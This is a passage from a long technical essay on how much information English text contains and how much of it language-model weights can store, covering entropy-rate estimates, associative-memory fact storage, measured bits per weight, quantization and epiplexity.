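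The entropy rate under this conjecture is zero. Someone who had read enough of a text could predict the rest with near certainty, which Dębowski considered unrealistic, though he added "But we may be wrong." He and others prefer a weaker version, in which a text of n characters contains about

h × n + c × n^β bits

where h is the entropy rate, c is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. The first term grows in proportion to the text and represents choices that stay unpredictable however much the reader has read. The second grows more slowly and represents what earlier text teaches about later text. Hilberg's original conjecture is the special case with h = 0 and β = ½.

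Dębowski explains the second term by suggesting that texts describe an unlimited number of facts but keep returning to the same ones. He proved that if a text of length n repeatedly describes n^β independent facts, the information shared between two neighboring blocks of that length grows at least as fast as n^β. A random text generator with a finite number of internal states cannot produce this growth, because one block helps predict the next only by indicating which state the generator is in.

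Several tests support the weaker version, although they disagree about β. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that, with one of the compression programs Dębowski used, the shared information grew as a power of the length for ordinary text but only logarithmically for the output of a simple statistical source. In *L²M* (2025), Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information shared by the two halves of a passage, measuring how much shorter the code for the second half became when the model had the first half as context. The estimate followed a power law over thousands of tokens, both in books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia. Earlier estimates of β ranged from Hilberg's 0.5 to about 0.95. Chen and colleagues think the highest was probably too high and their own measurements probably too low.

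### Measurements with language models

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, the physicists Colin Scheibner, Lindsay Smith and William Bialek repeated Shannon's experiment with language models as the guessers. Models output probabilities directly, so they didn't need a betting game. They could also use contexts about a hundred times longer than Shannon's.

The researchers used OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, Qwen3 8B from Alibaba, and a model with 1.7 billion weights that they trained themselves on less than a hundredth as much text as the others. The test texts came from nine collections, including web pages from a filtered corpus called C4, ordinary and Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with summaries and analyses, and two sets of poems. For the main comparison, they averaged over 30,000 web texts and left out any with fewer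 than 4,096 tokens, so the same texts contributed at every context length.

On web text, the code length per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau for any model. At 100 characters, the results were within Shannon's bounds. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, which had the least training and could accept only 2,048 tokens, did slightly worse, but its curve had a similar shape. Wikipedia text also became steadily more predictable. Poems had longer code lengths and appeared to plateau. It isn't clear whether this difference comes from the poems themselves or from how much poetry the models were trained on.

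Part of the decline comes from tokens that become almost certain. As the context grew, the model's uncertainty about the next token was close to zero in more and more cases, which Scheibner and colleagues call "emergent certainty". This contributed about as much to the fall in average uncertainty as a general decrease across the remaining tokens. Spelling and grammar, which take effect at short range, did not produce this cluster of near-certain tokens. Names and phrases that a document repeats are one likely source, since they can be hard to predict the first time and easy after that.

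In a second test, which used no language model, the physicists counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance in the text. They found weak but measurable correlations across thousands of characters, so the long-range structure is in the text itself. The correlations shrank roughly as the distance to the power −0.12 in web text, but dropped more abruptly after about 1,000 characters in Wikipedia. Models learn this long-range structure late. When Scheibner and colleagues followed their own model through training, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while its predictions from long contexts improved slowly throughout.

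Code length is an upper bound on entropy. It equals the entropy plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the size of that penalty is unknown. For three of the models, the average code length with long contexts nearly matched the uncertainty in the model's own predictions. A perfect model would show this match, but so would an imperfect model whose probabilities are well calibrated. Qwen3 was overconfident, with less uncertainty in its predictions than its code lengths justified.

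The decline is much slower than the tenfold fall that Hilberg's formula implies between 100 and 10,000 characters. Shannon's upper bound at 100 characters is 1.3 bits, so a tenfold fall would leave at most 0.13 bits, and the measured code lengths are several times that. Scheibner and colleagues consider them consistent with an entropy rate that approaches zero as context grows without limit. But the curve is still falling slowly at 10,000 characters, which is also consistent with it leveling off not far below its value there.

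### Two explanations of the measured values

Two theories from 2026 try to explain the entropy of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the way texts divide into parts. A story splits into a few episodes, an episode into scenes, and so on down to single tokens. The model assumes that each piece splits at random into at most K parts, with every way of placing the cuts equally likely. If K is 4, a piece of ten tokens can split in 286 ways, so specifying one takes 8.2 bits. The bits for all the splits in a long text add up to an average per token that depends only on K. When K is 4, this average is about 3.6 bits.

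To choose K, the team had language models divide real texts into meaningful chunks and compared the chunk sizes with those from the random model. For fiction from Reddit, the best value was 4. In a separate test on 925 of these stories, the average code length under Llama 3.3 70B was 3.7 bits per token, close to the predicted 3.6. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people and 6 for modern poetry, and measured code lengths increased in the same order.

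The agreement is striking because K came from the chunk sizes, not the code lengths. But the theory only counts ways to cut up a text, and the cuts don't determine the words. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model word choice, grammar or knowledge of the world, and that the chunks may partly reflect the habits of the models that made them. The numerical match also depends at least partly on the size of Llama's tokens, because longer tokens each cover more text and so raise the measured bits per token, while the predicted value for a given K stays the same.

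*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) explains how the code length falls with context. The theory treats each document as following its own variant of a randomly generated grammar, with some rules active and others not. A reader has to work out the variant from the text. In the simplest version, the first use of a rule reveals one bit about the document's grammar, and later uses reveal nothing more about it. New rules appear less and less often as a text goes on, much as new words do, so the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the grammar keeps shrinking. The rest of the uncertainty would remain even for a reader who knew the grammar.

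De Giuli fitted this theory to the curves that Scheibner and colleagues had published. The fits are good over most of the range and level off at 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for web text, depending on the model. For OLMo 2, the floor is 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. (De Giuli's table seems to list three of the web values against the wrong models. Converting his per-token figures gives 0.72 for OLMo, 0.71 for Llama, 0.76 for Qwen and 0.84 for the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained.)

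These floors differ across the four models, so they can't all be the entropy rate of web text, which has a single value. The least-trained model has the highest floor, as expected if the model's own errors contribute to it. The fitted curves for Llama and Qwen also flatten while the measured code lengths are still falling. Very different assumptions about how much each rule reveals fit the data equally well, so the good fits are weak evidence that real documents work this way.

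### The best models and the constant in scaling laws

Larger models have lower code lengths. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) quotes results from the company DeepSeek on excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. Llama 3.1 405B needed 0.54 bits per byte, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, needed 0.55. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The Pile dates from 2020, so the models may have trained on some of the excerpts. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averages the same 0.54 bits on the newly published material mentioned above, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of text.

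Scaling laws provide another estimate of how far code lengths can fall. Developers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to their average code length per token:

code length = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E. Many researchers therefore interpret E as the entropy of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, estimated it in 2022 at 2.44 bits per token (1.69 with natural logarithms). Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024 and got about 2.6 bits. At four to five characters per token, the estimates come to 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character.

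Such estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate well beyond the measurements, which magnifies small errors. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the last, need 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 bits per character. The improvement halves each time, so the series approaches a limit of 0.6. If the third result were 0.01 lower, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.56, and if it were 0.01 higher, about 0.64.

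Even an exact value of E would apply only to one kind of network, trained with one method on one mixture of text at a fixed context length, and a better design could go below it. E is the limit as models grow at a fixed context length, so it also differs from De Giuli's floor, which is the limit as the context grows for a fixed model.

### Three meanings of "information content"

Whether human text contains little information depends on which of three quantities one means. The first is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per character that no predictor can remove. The second is the total information in a corpus, meaning the size of its shortest exact description. The third is the part of that description that captures regularities shared across the corpus, such as grammar, vocabulary, and facts that many documents repeat. They are related approximately as follows:

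total information = shared regularities + entropy rate × length

In the earlier example of the biased coin, the regularity took up only about ten of the 479 bits.

For text, the rate is low, but the corpora are enormous. At 0.5 bits per character, slightly below what the best models in the Pile test achieved, the second term for Llama 3's 67 trillion characters of training text comes to

67 trillion × 0.5 bits = 33.5 trillion bits ≈ 4.2 TB

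which is still about 260 times the size of Llama 3 8B's weights.

Hilberg's original conjecture would not close the gap, even though it implies an entropy rate of zero. It concerns one continuous text, while a training corpus consists of billions of separate documents, each of which starts with new uncertainty. Under the square-root rule, with 1 bit per character at 100 characters, a document of 10,000 characters contains about 2,000 bits. Llama 3's training text would make 6.7 billion documents of that length, containing 1.7 TB of information in total.

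The strong form of Wolfram's idea, that nearly all human text could be reconstructed from very little information, is therefore hard to reconcile with any of these estimates. The weaker form concerns only the regularities that texts share, which can contain little information even when the text as a whole contains a lot. If the information in these regularities grew as the square root of the amount of text, a corpus 10,000 times as large would contain only 100 times as much of it. But the evidence for such growth comes from single documents and covers only thousands of tokens, so it can't establish how many gigabytes the regularities of a whole corpus take up. Measuring that requires looking at what models learn, for example the structural information in their weights.

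## How weights store facts and how many bits they can hold

Everything a model retains from its training text has to fit in its weights. Developers never assign a weight to a particular fact, so the same weights have to store multiple facts. The simplest explanation of how they can do this is the associative memory, an idea from neural network research in the early 1970s.

### Facts as sums of products

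Inside a language model, each token corresponds to a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The dot product measures how well two vectors match. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 1) have a dot product of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Vectors at right angles have a dot product of zero. A weight matrix is a grid of weights. Multiplying it by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with that vector, and the results form a new vector.

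An associative memory represents a fact as a pair of vectors, such as a key for France and a value for its capital, Paris. Multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key gives a grid of products, written vkᵀ. To store several facts in one matrix W, one adds up their grids:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Here are three facts with vectors of three entries each.

| Fact | Key | Value |
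|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Japan → Tokyo | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Egypt → Cairo | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) |

The three grids add up to a matrix with the rows (−1, −3, 1), (−1, 1, −3) and (−1, 1, 1). None of these nine weights belongs to a single fact. Multiplying the matrix by the key for France gives (−3, −3, 1), which is a mixture of all three values:

3 × Paris + 1 × Tokyo + 1 × Cairo = (−3, −3, 1)

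Paris has a factor of 3 because the key for France has a dot product of 3 with itself. The other two keys each have a dot product of 1 with it, so their values are also added to the result as interference. The result therefore differs from the vector for Paris, but the model only has to find the best match among the possible answers. The result has a dot product of 7 with the value for Paris and −1 with each of the other two. Queries for Japan and Egypt also work, with a score of 9 for the right capital and at most 1 for a wrong one.

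The plain sum fails when a fourth fact is added to this matrix. If Peru has the key (−1, 1, 1) and Lima the value (−1, −1, −1), adding their products makes Paris and Lima tie for France, with a score of 8 each. Some other choices of the nine weights would still get all four capitals right. Training can find such weights because it repeatedly corrects errors, whereas the plain sum adds each fact without adjusting for the others.

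### Nearly perpendicular vectors

If all the keys were perpendicular, the facts would not interfere with each other, but a matrix of d × d weights could store only d facts, because a space with d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions. The matrix can store many more facts if the keys are allowed to overlap slightly. Two random vectors of length 1 in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative, and the number of vectors that can be this close to perpendicular grows exponentially with the dimension. Each extra fact then adds only a little interference, much of which cancels out. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random vectors the number of facts a matrix can store is roughly proportional to its number of weights, d², instead of d.

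The exact limit is now known for large matrices. Suppose a matrix stores n facts whose keys and values are random vectors of length about 1. The correct answer to a query then scores about 1, while the wrong answers have random scores with a typical size of √n/d. The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, where ln is the natural logarithm. The correct answer wins if this is less than 1:

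(√n / d) × √(2 ln n) < 1, which means d² > 2n ln n

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved that this rough estimate gives the true limit. Some matrix almost certainly retrieves all n facts if it has more than 2n ln n weights, and no matrix does if it has fewer. A matrix with d = 1,000 has a million weights, so it can store about 46,500 facts instead of 1,000. Choosing one answer out of 46,500 takes 15.5 bits, so the matrix holds about 0.7 bits per weight.

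The plain sum of products falls short of this limit. Barnfield and colleagues needed four times as many weights to guarantee that it works. Interference also changes the correct scores, so by chance some end up low and others higher than they need to be. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived the same limit from a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of wrong answers. They found that the best weights raise the correct scores only just above the strongest competitor.

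Barnfield and colleagues show that when the number of facts is a fixed fraction of the number of weights, a large matrix cannot retrieve them all perfectly, but it can still rank the correct answer above most of the others.

### Do transformers work this way?

Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately, using weight matrices with a simple function between them. Given "The capital of France is", attention could carry information about France to the last word, where an MLP could use it as a key to look up Paris.

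Several kinds of evidence suggest that language models store facts in their MLP layers. In 2021, Geva and colleagues interpreted these layers as key-value memories. A year later, Meng and colleagues altered a model's internal activity while it recalled facts, and concluded that it stored them mainly in the middle-layer MLPs. Other researchers have used this view to edit individual facts by changing selected weights.

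Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested the idea by swapping parts between two versions of a small model. They trained one-layer transformers on one set of random sequences and then on another, after which the models had forgotten the first set. When they combined the MLP weights from the first stage of training with the attention weights from the second, recall of the first set rose above chance without retraining. The MLP must therefore have held at least some of the information about particular sequences.

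Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed that one can rewrite the calculation of practically any MLP as an associative memory that first transforms its keys. This holds whatever the MLP does, so it doesn't show that a trained model uses its MLPs to store facts. Their stronger result is a method for building MLPs that store facts and work inside a transformer. Attention supplies slightly noisy keys, so the correct answer must beat its competitors by a margin on a perfect key to still win on a noisy one. The number of made-up facts their MLPs could store grew almost in proportion to the number of weights. Replacing a whole MLP with a newly built one also changed selected facts almost perfectly, while earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30 percent when they had to change a tenth of the facts.

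Transformers can also store facts outside their MLP layers. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its MLP. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that transformers without MLP layers stored about as much as ordinary ones after long training, but much less after short training.

Models can also store facts in the embedding table, which contains the vector for each token. The associative memory above takes these vectors as given, but real models learn them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found that each subject's vector came to contain all the answers about that subject, added together. The MLP only selected the one that answered the question. To check this, they froze the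 MLP, invented new facts and wrote them into the subject vectors. The frozen MLP then answered many questions about these facts, which it had never processed.

For full-sized language models, the evidence for this second arrangement is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues used a linear formula to read facts about a subject from the internal activity of five models, most accurately in the later middle layers. On a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, the formula picked the right answer 53 to 55 percent of the time for facts the models knew, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. These results show that the information is present in linear form, but not that the models use it. The subject's input vector contained less of this information, so earlier layers must have added some. MLPs acting as lookup tables could do this.

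Associative memory is therefore a proven way for weights to store facts, and language models probably use it in part. Researchers have to measure how much models store in real training, because the mechanism alone does not show this.

### Filling a model with random data

A model can often predict a sentence it was trained on without having memorized it, because grammar and common knowledge make the sentence likely. Morris and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement over guessing must come from memory.

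They built sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 options. A token then takes 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. The amount a model has memorized is the number of bits it saves:

bits memorized = bits in the random data − code length of the data under the trained model

If a trained model reduces the code length of a sequence from 704 bits to 104, it has stored 600 bits of the sequence. The team trained GPT-style transformers with roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights on data sets of many sizes. Each training run took a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step.

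Models memorized a data set completely if it was small enough. As the data sets grew, the total number of bits memorized rose until it reached a plateau. Beyond that point, models memorized less of each sequence, but the total stayed the same. This plateau is the model's capacity, and it grew in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences.

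Individual models stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per weight at the usual 16-bit precision. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best possible weights, so these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold. On the largest data sets, one model fell short of its plateau by nearly a fifth with four million sequences and by almost half with eight million. It had processed each sequence only about 500 times in the first case and 250 in the second, and the team expected the totals to keep rising with more training.

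The researchers then repeated the experiment with 32 bits per weight instead of 16. Average capacity rose 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so nearly all of the added bits went unused as memory.

### Repeating the test on web text

With real text, some of the saving comes from knowledge of the language, so Morris and colleagues compared each model with a stronger one that had trained on far more text. They counted as memorized only the bits a model saved beyond this reference. They used 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. After cutting the text into passages, they removed duplicates again, because otherwise 1 to 2 percent of the passages would have been identical.

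Memorization again increased with the amount of training text until it reached the model's capacity. With still more text, memorization began to fall, and the models became better at predicting text they had not trained on. One interpretation is that a model can record each passage separately until its capacity is full, after which it can improve only by storing what different passages have in common.

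The team also gave the models the first half of each passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. Models trained on very small data sets reproduced every passage. As the training set grew, the share of passages they reproduced fell until it almost exactly matched the share for passages they had never trained on. The models could reproduce some of those unseen passages because the continuations were easy to guess. So when the training set was large and had no duplicates, extracting a passage was no longer evidence that the model had memorized it.

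A related test uses a passage's code length to guess whether the passage was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. It predicts that for a model with at least 100 training tokens per weight, the test does no better than chance on an average passage. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. The prediction is about average passages, though, and real training corpora also contain repeated ones, including whole books that some models can recite.

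### Counting facts

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know how many facts a model can store when it learns them from sentences. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and generated English biographies from these details. The facts about one person, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. They counted only the names and facts toward a model's total, not phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members".

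After training on each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At this rate, a model with 100 million weights could learn the details of about 3.8 million people, including their names. After training on each fact only 100 times, models stored about 1 bit per weight.

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, in any wording. In the main experiment, each person's biography was worded differently almost every time. Repeating one fixed biography 1,000 times gave a slightly lower capacity, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to space wasted on storing the exact sentences. Fixed wording also made the facts harder to use, which the bit count doesn't measure. Models trained on varied wording could answer questions about the facts after some further training on question-and-answer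 pairs, while those trained on fixed wording had memorized the biographies but could answer almost no questions about them.

Capacity dropped sharply when most of the text was useless. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each person seldom appeared even once. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models had stored only a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the filler. More training narrowed the gap to a factor of 3 after 300 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a factor of 2. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm, so the loss came from the constant supply of new details that the models saw too rarely to learn.

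A model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token, as Motif 3 does, seems to lose little storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model that used 8.8 percent of its weights at a time, and its capacity, counting all its weights, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's.

### Measurements from 2026

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears at first to contradict the idea of a fixed capacity per weight. The researchers looked for the smallest width (the number of entries in a model's vectors) at which a one-layer transformer could memorize a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training settings carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough, which gives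 just 4,617 weights in the attention and MLP.

Each of those facts is one of 16,640 possible answers, which takes 14 bits to specify, so the whole set contains about 700,000 bits. The 4,617 weights can't hold all of it, because each would have to store about 150 bits and is only a 32-bit number. The rest must be in the embedding table, which had a row for every subject and contained 99 percent of the model's weights. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for their six largest data sets, close to the figure of Allen-Zhu and Li. Their result shows that facts can move into the embeddings, as in the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues. It does not show that the model as a whole stores more per weight as it grows.

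Two other studies found lower values. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per weight in transformers with only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights, trained to match short random inputs with random labels. Their training settings discouraged memorization. At each step, dropout randomly switched off a fifth of the signals in part of the network, and strong weight decay pulled the weights toward zero. They state that their figure is not an upper limit for this kind of network.

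Nguyen and colleagues trained models on random 100-bit sequences and found that they stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per weight. Some sequences appeared millions of times in training and others only a few dozen times, roughly as common and rare facts do in real text. The models also memorized faster as they trained. After a switch to entirely new sequences, they needed fewer exposures than at the start, and the largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences from a single exposure. The number of exposures needed to learn a fact therefore depends on the model's size and what it has already learned.

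### Why the figures differ

| Study | Data | Exposures per item | What counts as stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | hundreds to over 100,000 | any saving in code length | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | up to 40,000 | only complete, error-free sets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 1,000 | code length saved on names and facts | about 2 |
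| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | 100 | code length saved on names and facts | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | up to 5,000 | any saving in code length | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random bits | dozens to millions | sequences at least 90% correct | 0.5 to 1 |

Training length accounts for part of the spread, as the two results of Allen-Zhu and Li show. It can't explain why Basareh and colleagues still found little more than 2 bits with 40,000 exposures. Their definition is stricter than that of Morris and colleagues, which counts partial knowledge. For example, a model that raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 3 has saved 9.4 of the 11 bits, but its answer is still wrong if it gives another token a higher probability. The model would fail a test that requires every answer to be right, and would need extra weights to pass.

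Nguyen and colleagues counted all 100 bits of a sequence once the model got 90 percent of it right, which can overstate how much the model learned. They ignored sequences below that threshold, which can understate it.

The training data also affect the result. A model can only memorize random tokens. A model that learns from English sentences also has to store vocabulary and sentence patterns, which take up weights but aren't included in Allen-Zhu and Li's count of facts. Song and Ye used the same measure as Morris and colleagues but with much smaller models, dropout and strong weight decay, any of which could have lowered their result.

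For a model like Llama 3 8B, 3.6 bits per weight is best read as a generous estimate of what training could store under ideal conditions. For facts in ordinary text, a more realistic estimate is 2 bits per weight if the facts come up often, and 1 bit or less if they are rare. The only certain maximum is the size of the storage format, which is 16 bits for a 16-bit weight.

### Rounding the weights

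Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits, a weight can take only 256 different values, and with 4 bits only 16, so the original numbers have to be rounded. If the model performs just as well after rounding, the discarded digits held no information that affected its performance.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' weights after training. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 caused no noticeable loss, even in models that were already full, at 2 bits of facts per weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. The test with full models matters most, because a model with plenty of unused capacity might show no loss only because it had stored little.

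These results help explain why conventional compressors hardly shrink a file of weights, even though half the bits in Allen-Zhu and Li's models could be removed without affecting the stored facts. The last digits of a weight are largely due to chance during training. They look random, so a compressor can't shorten them, but they store almost nothing about the text.

Rounding trained weights to 4 bits moves each one slightly, which adds noise to every stored fact at once, and a model near its storage capacity can tolerate little noise. The loss of facts at 4 bits therefore does not prove that a 4-bit weight is too small to hold 2 bits of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that training with the rounding in place may preserve more.

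Morris and colleagues mention that other researchers have rounded the weights of language models to fewer than 2 bits each while keeping much of the models' usefulness. A model rounded this way can't hold 3.6 bits of information per weight. Either the original model had not filled its capacity, or the rounding destroyed details that the tests of usefulness didn't measure. If the second is true, general test scores are a weak guide to how much a model has stored.

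By the same reasoning, rounding should do more harm to models that trained on more text per weight, since they have had more opportunity to fill their capacity. Llama 3 8B trained on a lot of text for its size, so the finer digits of its weights may matter more than those of a same-sized model trained on less. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that 8 bits per weight should still be enough for the facts, though their largest models had only a sixteenth as many weights.

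### The limit for Llama 3 8B

At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity of Llama 3 8B is

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 GB

This capacity is less than a quarter of the 16 GB file, and about 0.07 percent of the roughly 5 TB needed to encode the training text exactly. The estimate extrapolates from measurements on models with at most 20 million weights to a model with 8 billion, but an error of a factor of two or three would barely change the comparison. If the model used its entire capacity to store exact passages, and somehow still predicted text as well as it does now, it could hold about 48 GB of the 67 TB of training text.

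The same capacity can cover much more when it is used for separate facts. At 2 bits per weight, the model could store 16 billion bits. That is enough for biographical details of some 340 million people, at 47.6 bits each, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, though their figure for the amount of knowledge in those sources is a rough guess. A real model would store less than this, because most facts on the web don't appear in a thousand different wordings and most of the surrounding text is more like the useless biographies in their experiment. Its weights also have to hold the grammar, vocabulary and other regularities it uses to predict text it hasn't memorized.

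## How much of the text's structure the weights have learned

Training could store at most 3.6 GB in a model like Llama 3 8B, and it may store much less. Before training, the weights are random numbers generated by a short program, so anyone who knows the program and its starting number (the seed) can recreate all 16 GB. A few steps of training on a handful of sentences change nearly every weight, but the program, the seed and the sentences are still enough to recreate the weights. Training has therefore added no more information than the sentences contain.

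Rounding a model's weights produces a file whose size depends on the number of weights, however little they have learned, as Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding*. The file's size therefore can't show how much of the text's structure the weights have learned. A better measure has to start from the training itself and from a definition of what there is to learn.

### Structure and randomness

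Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define the learnable part of a body of data by means of a two-part code. They consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within a computing limit T, and take the one that minimizes

length of P + average code length of X under P

The average runs over all the data sets that the same source could have produced. If P* is the best program, the two parts of its total are

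S_T(X) = length of P*

H_T(X) = average code length of X under P*

S_T is the structural information, called epiplexity, and H_T is the random remainder. In the earlier example of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, S_T is the ten or so bits that encode the bias, and H_T is 469 bits.

A random string of a million bits has almost no structural information. The best program treats all strings as equally likely, which takes only a few bits to state, and the unpredictable remainder is the full million bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has almost no structural information, because a short program predicts everything after the first digit. Text has a lot of structural information and a large remainder. Each word, rule or fact added to a program improves its predictions of text, and belongs in the best program if it saves more bits than it takes up. A fact that takes 100 bits to state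 and saves 5 bits at each occurrence is worth including if it occurs more than 20 times.

The computing limit matters because some data look random only to an observer who can't calculate enough. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited computing could find the seed by trying every one, so for that observer the string contains little more information than the seed and the generator. Finzi and colleagues proved that under a realistic limit the string is almost entirely random remainder, on the standard assumption that such generators exist.

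Limited computing can also make a simple source complicated to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step. A table of eight entries sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They quickly learned to predict rule 15, so its data contained little structural or random information. They made no progress on rule 30, so its data counted as purely random. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated structural information was high. In a related test with more computing, models that worked through intermediate steps eventually did better than those that predicted the answer directly, and the estimated structural information dropped abruptly, probably because the step-by-step models had learned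 to apply the short rule itself.

Predicting data can require more structure than producing it. The writer of a murder mystery may choose the culprit first, while a reader trying to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this with random sequences of eight symbols. A table of probabilities determined which symbol was likely to follow which, and the models received the table with some parts missing. They learned both to use the parts they had and to infer the rest from the sequence. The structural information was higher than when the models had the whole table or none of it, although the program that generated the sequences never had to infer anything.

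### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks, and they describe each network by its training instead of its weights. The simpler of their two estimates is the overhead of a prequential code:

structural information ≈ Σ (code length of a block before training on it − its code length under the final model)

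Suppose a model needs 100, 70, 60, 55 and 55 bits for five successive blocks of data, and the final model needs 55 bits for each. The estimate of how much structure the weights have learned is the sum of the differences, 45 + 15 + 5 + 0 + 0 = 65 bits. On a graph of the loss (the average code length per token) during training, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small for random data, because the curve never falls, and for repeated data, because it falls almost at once. The area is large for text because the loss falls slowly over a long period.

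To estimate a data set's structural information, one then has to find the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within the computing limit. Finzi and colleagues counted about six operations per weight for each training token, and two per weight for each token the finished model encodes. They trained networks of many sizes and compared the total code lengths at each computing limit.

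The paper gives two reasons why the estimate is not rigorous. First, the estimate subtracts the code length of the text under the final model from the code length of the text and model together. Each is only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. If the text and model together take 100 bits and the text appears to need 90 bits given the model, the estimate for the model is 10 bits. But if a cleverer code could record the text in 70 bits given the model, the model would contain 30. Second, the argument at best shows that a program of the estimated length exists, not that it runs within the computing limit.

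In practice the area is usually several times larger than the estimate from requential coding, which is the more rigorous method. Prequential coding counts the whole gap between the current model and the best predictions at every step, even though one training step can close only a little of it.

### Recording only the teacher's choices

A prequential code must specify the exact text that the model trained on. Most of its bits record choices that make little difference to the trained model, such as which of several likely phrases an author used. Another text of the same kind would have produced an equally good model. Requential coding therefore records how to train a good model without recording any particular real text.

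The method uses two networks, a teacher and a student, which usually have the same design and initial weights. The teacher trains on real text, while the student trains only on text it has generated. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own predictions. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to accept one of them, following a rule that makes the accepted batches statistically the same as text from the teacher. The sender records only the number of the accepted batch, and the student then trains on that batch.

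The receiver starts with an identical student and the same seed for the random choices, so it can regenerate any candidate from its number. It trains its student on the same batches and ends up with the same weights, without needing the teacher or the real text.

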